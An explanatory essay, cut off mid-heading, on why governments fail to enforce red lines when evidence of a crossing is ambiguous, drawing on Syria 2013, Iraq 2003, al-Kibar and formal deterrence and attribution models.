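# Ambiguous evidence as a reason red lines go unenforced

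## What is a red line, and how can a crossing be in doubt?

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one government sets on another's conduct, backed by an explicit or implied threat of punishment. Governments have drawn red lines around troop movements, nuclear programmes, chemical weapons and territory. Passing the limit is a crossing, and carrying out the threatened punishment is enforcement. A protest, an inquiry or a lesser penalty does not count as enforcement. Many crossings go unenforced, and governments often explain their restraint by saying they could not establish whether the forbidden act took place, who was behind it, or whether it was exactly the act they had warned against. Outsiders have trouble telling whether that is the real reason or an excuse. This problem is old in arms control and has recently come up again for artificial intelligence, where one proposal,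 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

The practice of drawing red lines is older than the phrase. Wittner, in *Whose Red Lines?*, traces the phrase to the ancient "line in the sand" and dates its present use to the 1970s. According to a Stanford thesis, *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, scholars have not agreed on one definition. Most definitions, though, have the same two parts, a demand and a threat.

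A government can be vague about what it forbids or about how it will respond. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy listed what he would not accept in Cuba, including offensive ground-to-ground missiles, and said only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". The Soviets could tell what he had forbidden but not what he would do about it, and seven weeks later Kennedy was free to choose a naval blockade over an air strike. A threat also implies that a rival who stays short of the line will go unpunished, so drawing a line shows the rival how far it can safely go.

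President Obama's red line on Syria was vague about both what would cross it and how he would respond. At a news conference on 20 August 2012, a reporter asked what would bring him to intervene in the civil war. In what Erdem's *The trouble with "red lines"* calls an off-the-cuff answer, Obama said the red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which "would change my calculus". The following April, Shashank Joshi noted in *Red Lines and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, written for the London defence institute RUSI, that Obama had neither defined "a whole bunch" nor said that he would use force. "Moving around" also covers transporting weapons without firing them. Obama addressed the warning to "other players on the ground" as well, a phrase quoted in *Red Lines for War* (2015), so a rebel group that seized a depot might also have crossed the line.

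*Crossing the Red Line* (Robinson, Diehl and Pack, 2014) describes Obama's red line as a threat to retaliate if Syria ever used chemical weapons against the rebels. This version is stricter than Obama's original, because a single chemical shell would cross it but might not have crossed his.

Some vagueness is deliberate. Vladimir Putin, whom Wittner quotes, said in April 2021 that Russia would decide where its red line lay "in each specific case". Vagueness appeals to leaders because nobody can show that they failed to hold a line they never fixed. But Joshi, drawing on work with Hugh Chalmers, argues in a RUSI commentary that a line its author can reinterpret after the event invites testing, and that a government weakens the deterrent when it lowers its own risk of having to act.

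### Four kinds of doubt

The most basic doubt is whether the act happened. In its "Yellow Rain" charge of the 1980s, the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to win support for the claim, and according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001), many allies concluded that they could not trust Washington to keep the evidence straight. Physical samples do not always resolve this doubt. In April 2013 the White House had reports of Syrian blood samples that pointed to the nerve agent sarin, but it doubted the samples' chain of custody, the record of who held them between collection and analysis.

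It can also be unclear who carried out a known act. Establishing this is called attribution. When armed men without insignia took over Crimea in early 2014, nobody doubted the seizure, but Russia for a time denied that the men were its soldiers. Even when an attack is traced to a particular army, it may be unclear whether the leadership or a local commander ordered it. Joshi warned in his RUSI piece that if Washington demanded proof that an order came from the top, Syria's leaders would have a reason to give such orders deniably and let their subordinates appear to act alone.

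A crossing can also be in doubt because people disagree about what the words of the threat mean. In November 1968 American officials, negotiating over the sale of fighter aircraft, asked what Israel meant by its promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought that a device nobody had tested or advertised did not count. In Syria, there was a similar question about whether chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, counted. Obama's phrase "whole bunch" was also ambiguous. A limit on scale could refer to the size of one attack or to the number of attacks, and if it meant size, many small attacks might be allowed. The line is harder to draw in some subjects than in others. A ban on nuclear tests only has to distinguish an explosion from no explosion, but in biology, as Roberts observes, treaties permit defensive work and forbid offensive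 work, and the boundary between them is unclear.

The remaining doubt is about a limit that the rival has not yet reached. The usual example is breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *The new red line on Iran will fail* (Brewer and Nephew) describes a line that the Trump administration drew in 2019 against any cut in Iran's one-year breakout time. No event marks such a crossing, because inspectors can count centrifuges but breakout time has to be calculated, and competent analysts can disagree about the result. Lebovic (2016) sees a more basic problem. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, he argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb put too much weight on finding a line, out of a preference for tangible indicators, when the significance of those indicators depends on what the rival is trying to do.

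### Weaknesses a rival can use

This kind of doubt can arise by accident, but rivals also look for it. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger, who tries to take something without permission, and an adversary, who sets red lines to prevent it. The challenger's tool is the fait accompli, a limited gain taken in the hope that the victim will relent. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates it with an armed thief facing a man who holds a wallet. The thief could shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten to shoot and wait for him to hand it over, or grab it and bet that he will not fight to get it back. The last option is the fait accompli.

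A challenger makes its grab where the red line is weak. Altman argues that red lines with any of four weaknesses are especially vulnerable, and he and Nicholas Miller later applied this idea to nuclear programmes.

- An **arbitrary** line sits at no natural stopping point, so conduct just past it looks much like conduct just short of it. A national border stands out to everyone, and so does the first use of a nuclear weapon. A particular number of centrifuges does not. The rival can pass such a line by a little, and then by a little more, without ever giving obvious cause for war.
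- An **imprecise** line leaves the parties unable to say exactly where the limit falls. "A whole bunch" is the standing example.
- An **unverifiable** line is one whose author cannot reliably tell whether the rival has passed it.
- An **incomplete** line forbids some routes to a result and leaves another open. A government that denies a rival high-risk reactors and the plants that extract plutonium from their spent fuel, and forgets about uranium enrichment, has left it a road to the bomb.

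Unverifiable lines create doubt about whether an act happened and who did it, while imprecise lines lead to disputes over wording. A limit on how close a rival may come to a bomb tends to be both unverifiable and arbitrary, because nobody can observe breakout time directly and little changes when it falls from twelve months to eleven. Incomplete lines don't fit neatly under any of the four doubts, because a rival who goes around a line has not crossed it. The government that drew the line then has no crossing to punish, even though the outcome it hoped to prevent has occurred. Better intelligence helps only with unverifiable lines, since it cannot settle, for example, what "a whole bunch" means.

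Altman tests the theory on two Cold War crises, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis. In Berlin, each side pressed as far as it could without firing on the other. The Western powers had a written agreement with the Soviets for air corridors into the city but none for the roads and railways. When Soviet forces closed the land routes, the Western powers flew supplies in through the corridors, so Moscow had to either shoot down transport aircraft or let its blockade fail.

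For a broader test, Altman counted land grabs since 1918, meaning attempts to seize a small part of another state's territory. Two-thirds of them targeted a gray area. He counted only geographical gray areas, which were either islands lying awkwardly between two states' core territories or places where the border itself was ambiguous. He finds that gray areas made it easier to gain ground without provoking a war, and therefore made grabs more likely. His later figures for islands are consistent with this. He lists 36 island seizures since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and only one, Argentina's landing in the Falklands, led to war.

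The count is decent evidence that unclear limits invite a challenger to take things, but it has little bearing on what governments do when they cannot establish the facts, because land grabs are rarely secret. Britain knew within hours who had landed in the Falklands. The two-thirds figure also means little unless we know what share of the territory that states might have grabbed was gray to begin with. Islands between two countries and ambiguous strips of border are often small and thinly populated, and a victim may let them go for that reason. So even where a line was weak and a rival crossed it, the weakness need not have been the reason.

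Altman does not expect clearer wording to solve the problem either. He calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, meaning troops whom a rival would have to fight to take the ground, as in Cold War West Berlin. If those troops are attacked, there is much less room to dispute that the line has been crossed. But deploying them can provoke the other side, and tripwires suit red lines about territory far better than red lines about what happens in a laboratory.

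### After detection

Even if the doubt clears and everyone accepts that a crossing took place, the violator may still gain from it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point about treaties when most debate over arms control was about how to detect cheating. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it also fears consequences that outweigh the gain. In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), he added that a country planning a violation can also plan for the response, and may think it can discourage, evade or absorb it. In a passage that Roberts quotes, Iklé wrote that governments must therefore study what a violator "may do to escape the penalty of being detected".

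The argument reduces to a line of algebra. Let G be what the violator gains if nobody responds and C what it loses if somebody does. Let d be the chance of detection, and r the chance of a response once detection has happened. Cheating is a losing bet only when

d × r > G / (G + C).

If the penalty is three times the gain, the right-hand side is 0.25. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten and the government responds to one detection in five, the left-hand side is 0.18, so a cheater can expect to gain. Perfect inspectors would raise it only to 0.20, and a cheater could still expect to gain. If the government responded to three detections in ten, the left-hand side would be 0.27 with the original inspectors, and a cheater could expect to lose.

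The size of C matters as much. Iklé distinguished "restorative" military measures, which put the injured country back where it would have stood without the treaty, from punitive ones, which go beyond that. A merely restorative response sets C at about zero, so the violator risks nothing by trying. Iklé described the cheater's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures deter better, but Iklé expected them to burden the punisher too, with heavier defence spending and a sharper arms race. He said the injured side had to show in advance that it was ready to make this "double sacrifice".

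Iklé was pessimistic about r, mostly for reasons unrelated to evidence. The public around the world forgets quickly, the injured government may not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that has already ended, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. Evidence mattered because democracies need public support to impose penalties, and Iklé held that proof of a violation must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". A violator can therefore lower r without hiding the violation completely, by keeping the proof short of that standard. In the RUSI commentary, Joshi feared that Assad was learning in the spring of 2013 that he could use chemical weapons without penalty so long as the circumstances stayed uncertain and the scale stayed small.

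Doubt about a violation can be useful to allies as well as to the violator. After listing the occasions on which Washington had failed to persuade its allies, Roberts added that some of them must find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to accept it and join in punishing the violator.

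## How sure should a government be before it enforces a red line?

Nearly every alleged crossing of a red line leaves some doubt, so a government that waited for certainty would almost never enforce one. How much doubt it should accept depends on the stakes.

### The enforcement threshold

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the accused really crossed the line. G is the government's gain from punishing a real crossing, for instance by destroying a weapon or discouraging the next attempt. (In the algebra drawn from Iklé, G was the violator's gain.) L is the harm of punishing an innocent party. K is the cost of acting in either case, which covers military losses, money and the risk of a wider war. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of enforcement is

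p × G − (1 − p) × L − K,

which is positive only when p is greater than

p* = (L + K) / (G + L).

The enforcement threshold, p*, is the lowest probability of a real crossing at which enforcement is expected to do at least as much good as harm. The table assumes that G is 10 and L is 6. It gives the threshold for three values of K, along with the expected value of acting at 80 per cent confidence and at certainty.

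| K | p* | Value of acting at p = 0.8 | Value of acting at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.875 | −1.2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.125 | −5.2 | −2 |

If K is 2, the government must be more than 50 per cent sure before it enforces the red line. If K is 8, it must be almost 90 per cent sure. If K is 12, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so even certainty would not be enough.

Suppose a rival installs better air defences and K rises from 2 to 8. A government that is 80 per cent sure would have acted before but now holds back. If it explains that 80 per cent is not sure enough, it is telling the truth, but outsiders will look for a flaw in the evidence even though the evidence has not changed. A government with K at 12 can give the same explanation, but falsely, because it would hold back even at 100 per cent. Outsiders will think both governments are waiting for better evidence.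 Leaders have a reason to prefer that impression, since admitting that the rival is too strong to punish would reveal that they will not enforce the red line.

However large L becomes, p* stays below 1 as long as K is smaller than G. Fear of hitting the wrong party can therefore justify requiring very strong proof, but only the cost of acting can justify ignoring conclusive proof.

The formula treats p and K as separate, but evidence that persuades allies and voters also makes action easier, so a government that is already convinced may have good reason to look for proof it can show to others. It also ignores the option of waiting, which has value if better evidence is likely to arrive before the chance to act has gone. Nobody can measure G, L and K on a common scale, so the formula is more useful for seeing which way the threshold moves than for setting it in a crisis.

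### More than one suspect

When the doubt is about who carried out an act, p depends on the behaviour of every plausible suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In its game, one defender faces several potential attackers. One of them may, by chance, get an opportunity to attack and must decide whether to use it. The defender then sees a noisy signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, forms a belief about who is guilty, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom.

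In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates against a suspect only when its belief in that suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. This is the same threshold as p* in the formula above, with G − K = y and L + K = 1 − y. The model assumes that y is never negative, so the defender is always willing to punish an attacker it has identified for certain. It doesn't cover governments that would lose by doing so.

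The attacker, for its part, strikes when x exceeds the extra risk of retaliation that the attack brings. That extra risk is the sum, over every signal s, of

[Pr(s if it attacks) − Pr(s if nobody attacks)] × Pr(the defender retaliates against it after s).

Only the difference between the two probabilities deters, because an attacker may suffer retaliation even when it has done nothing.

A defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each. A false alarm is a perceived attack that never took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which was actually a simulated attack by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. Detection failure means missing a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed the damage from the Stuxnet worm on faulty parts and poor engineering. Misidentification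 means blaming the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for a series of computer break-ins by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

The model's main result is that aggression by one attacker encourages the others. For example, a trace might be three times as likely to come from an attack by country B as from one by country A. If both countries attack equally often, and leaving false alarms aside, the defender is 75 per cent sure that B is guilty, which is enough to retaliate if its threshold is 70 per cent. If A then triples its rate of attack, the same trace leaves the defender only 50 per cent sure. B can now attack without fear of retaliation on that evidence, so it attacks more. The escalation is limited because blame depends on how active each suspect is relative to the others, and the model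 has a single equilibrium. But a defender that watches only its most hostile rival makes it easier for other countries to attack without being blamed.

Some attackers leave false traces to obscure who was responsible. American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model implies that attackers will most often imitate rivals who are aggressive and easy to identify, because a defender readily suspects them.

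Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why Washington did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of break-ins at American military networks in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Chinese civilians or another state could have been responsible. This explanation is plausible, but Titan Rain is weak evidence for it because the hackers stole information, and governments seldom use force in response to spying even when they know who did it.

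### When better attribution backfires

In the model, better attribution often strengthens deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps because each remaining alarm becomes more credible. Detecting attacks that the defender used to miss helps if the defender can also tell who launched them, or if it identifies those attackers as reliably as the ones behind attacks it already detected. However, the defender is better off missing an attack altogether than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker, because the ambiguous evidence weakens its case against anyone else who leaves the same kind of evidence.

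Better detection can weaken deterrence. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one kind of trace can come only from Saudi Arabia. Iran then learns to catch every Israeli attack, but the newly caught ones leave that same trace. When Iran sees it, its confidence that Saudi Arabia attacked drops from 100 per cent to about 38 per cent, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks make Iran less sure about the traces it used to attribute to Israel, so it stops retaliating against Israel as well.

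A test that proves guilt can also weaken deterrence, even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States often punishes attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, although such a trace is sometimes a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use and that appears in a quarter of their attacks. Finding the snippet proves guilt, but its absence makes the server trace weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. In the worked example, the chance of retaliation after a server trace alone falls from two-thirds to one-third, and North Korea goes from attacking a quarter of the time to a third of the time. A government that becomes known for having a decisive test can expect the same problem whenever the test finds nothing.

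A wider choice of responses can weaken deterrence for a similar reason. A defender that acquires a milder weapon will be tempted to use it whenever the evidence is unclear, even when it would otherwise have hit back hard, and attackers who foresee this have less to fear. Adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model, although Baliga and colleagues note that the model leaves out some objections to threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack.

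### Committing in advance

Retaliation cannot undo an attack. A defender that waits until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate weighs the chance of hitting the right party but ignores how a tougher policy would have affected the attacker's choice. If it can commit beforehand, for example by publishing a doctrine or delegating authority to commanders, it retaliates more after at least some kinds of evidence, and every attacker attacks less.

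A government that commits to a response in advance should retaliate more often after strong evidence, but not after every signal. A firm response to strong evidence makes attacks rarer, so a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms. In one example, a defender that has made no commitment retaliates half the time after a middling signal and half the time after a strong one. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that a government should react very aggressively once the evidence meets its standard of proof, but that when there is a lot of noise "you might actually want to back off". He was arguing against blanket promises of overwhelming force. One such proposal, from Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, would hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their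 territory, which would mean retaliating based on a server's location.

A defender may still gain by being unclear about other things, such as its power to retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found equilibria in which a defender that cannot reliably attribute attacks benefits from sending noisy signals about that power. In one of them, the signals help the defender by luring the attacker into attacking more, so the benefit does not come from deterrence.

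These results all concern idealised players. Baliga and colleagues support theirs with incidents, which show that the mechanisms are possible but not how often they determine what a government does.

### Acts that stay below the threshold

A violator that can guess a government's threshold will choose acts that stay under it. A smaller act lowers G, because the government gains less by punishing it, and this raises p*. It usually leaves less evidence too, which lowers p. If L stays at 6 and K at 2, the threshold is 50 per cent for a large attack with a G of 10 and 80 per cent for a small one with a G of 4. If the large attack leaves the government 90 per cent sure and the small one leaves it 70 per cent sure, the government punishes only the large one, even though 70 per cent would have been enough to punish that attack.

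The violator can then repeat the small attack. Four small attacks do more damage than the one large attack, but a government that judges each separately will punish none of them. It would do better to judge them as a series. Even if a single innocent explanation could account for all four, so that the government is still only 70 per cent sure, punishing the series has a G of 16 and a threshold of 8/22, or about 0.36. Judging the series takes some discipline, because each incident sets off its own inquiry and none seems to warrant action by itself.

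Deniability affects only how sure a government can be that the accused crossed the line. A violator can choose an act that someone else could have carried out, or remove identifying marks, as Russia did with its soldiers' insignia in Crimea. If a government announces what proof it requires, the violator also learns which evidence to suppress, as Joshi feared would happen in Syria.

Committing to retaliate is hard because the promise deters only if the rival knows about it, but the more exactly the rival knows the terms, the better it can see what it can get away with. A government can ease this problem by publishing how it will respond to violations while keeping secret how it will detect them. Baliga and colleagues note that a defender that improves its information without the attackers' knowledge can only gain. They leave open whether a defender facing attacks of different sizes would do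 best to retaliate only against the largest and tolerate constant low-level intrusions.

### Iraq in 2003

These arguments mostly favour acting on imperfect evidence, at least when the evidence is fairly strong and acting risks little. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the usual argument for caution. The previous November, the UN Security Council had given Iraq a last chance to disarm or face "serious consequences". On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq had failed to take it. He promised "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", according to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). His "conservative estimate" was that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, and he described at least seven mobile factories for biological agents. He also said that most American experts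 believed Iraq wanted its high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, though he acknowledged that other experts thought they were for rocket bodies.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. It found no mobile biological factories and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and it concluded that the tubes were most likely for 81-millimetre rockets. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. Saddam Hussein also still intended to resume chemical weapons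 work once sanctions ended, but he did not have the arsenal that Powell had described.

In the formula's terms, the agencies reported a p that was much too high. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces this partly to analysts who "shifted the burden of proof" and in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, the analysts took contrary information as a sign of further concealment, so it could not lower p. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called it a cover story, although the tubes matched the dimensions and material of rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

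The agencies also counted some of their evidence more than once. Powell cited four human sources on mobile biological facilities, but the WMD Commission found that virtually all the intelligence on them came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Repeated reports on a topic in the President's daily briefings also seemed to confirm one another, even when they shared a source.

Suppose the odds that the factories exist are even, and each report is three times as likely if they exist as if they do not. Four independent reports raise the probability to almost 99 per cent. If all four repeat one man's story, they count as one report, and the probability is 75 per cent. With K at 8 and a threshold of 87.5 per cent, a government should act in the first case but not the second.

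The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) accuses the Bush administration of exaggerating and distorting the estimates to justify the war. Both can be true, since leaders can overstate an estimate that analysts reached honestly. People inside the agencies had serious doubts about Curveball before Powell spoke, but nobody passed them on to him.

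### The proof that governments asked for afterwards

After Iraq, governments had reason to doubt what their intelligence agencies told them, and they had seen how much harm a mistake could do. This influenced the Bush administration's response in April 2007, when Israeli officials showed it photographs of a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert that looked like a North Korean reactor. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb it. No public red line was at stake, but Bush still had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to justify force. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* recounts that Bush told his intelligence chiefs it had "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". They gave the material to two independent teams, asking one to prove that the building was a reactor and the other to prove that it was not. The sceptical team's best alternative explanation was that the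 building was a fake reactor.

Michael Hayden, the CIA director, then reported high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because analysts had found no plant for separating plutonium. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies called it a weapons programme. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis questioned this reasoning in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011). He pointed out that everyone in the room seemed to agree that the reactor made no sense except as part of a weapons programme, and that the agencies might not have found the separation plant. Waiting also had a drawback, because the best time to strike a reactor is before it starts operating. Lewis also cited Bob Woodward's reporting that Hayden had deliberately framed his findings to discourage a strike,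 and that the CIA specialists were later pleased to have avoided the overreach of the Iraq case.

The risks of an attack also mattered. In his memoir, quoted by Ynetnews, Bush wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback", and Zenko says Bush's main concern was the risk to American interests of another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country. Israel, which had supplied the photographs, destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The two governments had much the same evidence about the reactor, so they probably acted differently because they expected different gains and losses. For Israel, a plutonium reactor in a neighbouring enemy state made G far larger.

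In August 2013 the British government had to decide whether to join a strike on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013) says that the committee, the country's senior intelligence body, met to agree an assessment and met again two days later to review its confidence that the regime was responsible. It concluded publicly that this was "highly likely". Faulconbridge and Osborn reported in *Ghosts of Iraq war force Britain to delay Syria strike* that some members of parliament invoked the "lessons of Iraq" and still wanted more evidence before any vote for military action. The White House had also cited the lessons of past intelligence assessments that April, when it wanted firmer proof of earlier chemical weapons use in Syria.

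Prime Minister David Cameron tried to distinguish Syria from Iraq. He told the Commons that this time the case did not rest on "a specific piece or pieces of intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate*, 2013). He conceded that there was no "100% certainty" about who was responsible for the chemical attack, and complained that Iraq had poisoned "the well of public opinion" (HuffPost UK). The Conservative MP Ben Gummer said in the same Commons debate that Assad was lucky to face it in 2013 and not in 2002 (Parallel Parliament). The government lost the vote 285 to 272 (UK Parliament, *House of Commons debate on Syria*, 2013).

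A higher standard of proof can explain only part of the defeat. Memories of Iraq can make a legislator distrust an intelligence assessment, but they can also make the legislator fear a long war, and in the formula that fear is part of K. The Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war* attributes Labour's opposition to political opportunism as well as to memories of Iraq. When the Commons debated Syria again in 2018, members dwelt on the consequences of staying out, and several renounced their 2013 votes, saying they had miscalculated.

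## Did disputed evidence delay a US response in Syria in 2013?

Between April and August 2013, the Obama administration publicly stated three times how confident it was that Syria had used chemical weapons. It reported "varying degrees of confidence" on 25 April, then high confidence on 13 June and 30 August. Governments seldom disclose this much, and these statements can be compared with US actions to see whether the response kept pace with the administration's confidence.

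### The first reports

The earliest serious report came from the city of Homs, where an attack allegedly took place on 23 December 2012. In January, American diplomats in Turkey cabled Washington that Assad's forces had probably used poison gas there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House suspects Syria used chemical weapons, seeks inquiry*. The diplomats relied on interviews with opposition activists, doctors and defectors. American experts also detected traces of chemicals in soil samples supplied by another country's spy service, but an American official admitted that Washington did not know where the soil came from. The UN mission that looked into the allegations found the information on Homs too thin to investigate, according to its final report, which Ban (2013) passed on in *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General*.

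On 19 March 2013 people fell ill at Khan al-Assal, a suburb of Aleppo. This time both sides agreed that there had been a poison attack, but each blamed the other. The Syrian government complained first, writing to the UN that "armed terrorist groups" had fired a rocket that landed 300 metres from an army position, killing 25 people and injuring more than 110 civilians and soldiers. The next day it asked for an investigation. France and Britain then asked the UN to investigate two other alleged attacks as well, one in Homs and one near Damascus.

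Syria would admit inspectors only to Khan al-Assal, but UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon insisted that they examine every credible allegation. Ban records that an advance team waited in Cyprus from 7 April to 12 May and then left. Inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, five months after the Khan al-Assal attack.

Several US allies alleged that chemical weapons had been used in Syria before the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Evidence of Syrian Sarin Use* lists Britain, France, Israel and Qatar among the governments that had made allegations by late April. On 23 April, Brigadier General Itai Brun, a senior Israeli intelligence officer, said that to the best of Israel's understanding there had been lethal use of chemical weapons. Three days later, Prime Minister Cameron spoke of growing evidence and thought government forces were probably responsible. None of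 these governments had inspectors at the sites either.

Another attack took place at Saraqib in northern Syria on 29 April, too late to affect the American letter of 25 April. Britain reported the attack to the UN in May, and in June France gave the UN mission information that it said pointed to sarin.

### The letter of 25 April

On 24 April eight senators asked President Obama whether the Assad regime had used chemical weapons since the conflict began. The White House replied the next day that the intelligence agencies assessed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the regime had used sarin on a small scale. The phrase could mean that some agencies were surer than others, or that the evidence was stronger for some incidents. The press secretary, Jay Carney, did not explain it when a reporter asked him to.

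The letter said this was not enough because the chain of custody was unclear for the evidence, which included "physiological samples" such as blood and hair, so the administration could not confirm how the exposure had occurred. In a background call that afternoon, the White House (2013) set out the standard of proof it required before acting. An unnamed official said that intelligence assessments "are not alone sufficient" and that, given US history with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, the information had to be "airtight".

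Intelligence agencies could be 95 per cent sure and still not meet that standard, because the official was asking for evidence that the administration could show in public and others could check.

A reporter asked whether Syria was so chaotic that nobody could ever meet the standard. The official replied that the simplest way to meet it was to let UN inspectors in, and that otherwise the Syrian opposition and allied governments could help corroborate reports. Neither was likely to produce conclusive proof, because the accused government controlled the inspectors' access and the opposition had an obvious interest in seeing Assad blamed.

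Carney faced the same question the next day, when a reporter asked whether the difficulty of finding definitive proof made the red line "more rhetorical than practical". In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney* (2013), he acknowledged that the concern was real but said the administration had already gathered some evidence and could gather more. He called the existing evidence "not an airtight case" and declined to set a deadline for the inquiry. A government that demands airtight proof and sets no deadline can wait as long as it likes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and belonged to Obama's party, thought Syria had already crossed the line and that waiting invited larger attacks.

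The administration had announced a very high standard of proof, but the official on the call refused to say what would follow if it was met. He said that all options were on the table and that they could run across a "broad spectrum".

Obama did much the same at a news conference on 30 April. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference* (2013), he said there was evidence of chemical weapons use, but his government did not know how or when it had happened, or "who used them". The official had been less doubtful five days earlier, saying that any use "would very likely have originated with the Assad regime", which still controlled the stockpile. Obama added that if he acted without hard evidence, he might be unable to "mobilize the international community". Asked whether a "game changer", his term for chemical weapons use, meant military action, he said it meant he would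 have to rethink his range of options.

His remark about the international community suggests that the administration was looking for proof partly to persuade others. Officials that spring did not distinguish between needing to persuade others and being unsure themselves.

### What a chain of custody proves

A chain of custody shows that a laboratory sample came from a particular patient or patch of ground, at a known place and time, and that nobody swapped or contaminated it on the way. The United Nations (2013) described how its inspectors maintained one after a much larger attack in August. They recorded and witnessed the collection of each sample, sealed it, and kept it in at least one inspector's possession. They handed the samples to laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, with Syrian representatives as witnesses. The samples then went in sealed portions to separate laboratories, and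 every transfer had a receipt.

A *Foreign Policy* article, republished by Brookings as *Source*, reports that the blood samples from spring 2013 took two weeks to reach Western hands and that American officials could not say for sure who had handled them. Sarin in a patient's blood has few innocent explanations, but someone could have mislabelled the tube, added sarin to the sample later, or deliberately exposed a person to it.

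Even a perfect chain of custody does not identify the attacker. Rhodes said in June, in *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes*, that a positive result shows that someone was exposed to sarin but "does not tell us how or where" it happened, or who was responsible. A sound record of the sampling would have helped establish how and where. To show who did it, investigators need other evidence, such as the path of a rocket, an intercepted order, or knowledge of who has the agent and the means to deliver it. The missing paperwork could therefore explain Obama's uncertainty about when and how people were exposed, but he could not have learned from complete records "who used" the weapons.

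Syria's refusal to admit inspectors weakened the chain of evidence more than it reduced the ability of laboratories to detect chemical agents. In *U.S. Says Chemical Weapons Used in Syria*, Davenport and Horner quote chemical weapons specialist Amy Smithson, who explained that samples degrade along known chemical pathways and that laboratories can reliably identify what remains. A British laboratory found traces of sarin and mustard gas in samples collected in the Iraqi town of Halabja more than four years after Saddam Hussein's forces gassed it in 1988. In August 2013, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee likewise saw no immediate time limit on how long samples would remain useful, but warned that delay would make the chain of evidence harder to establish "beyond a reasonable doubt".

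### The finding of 13 June

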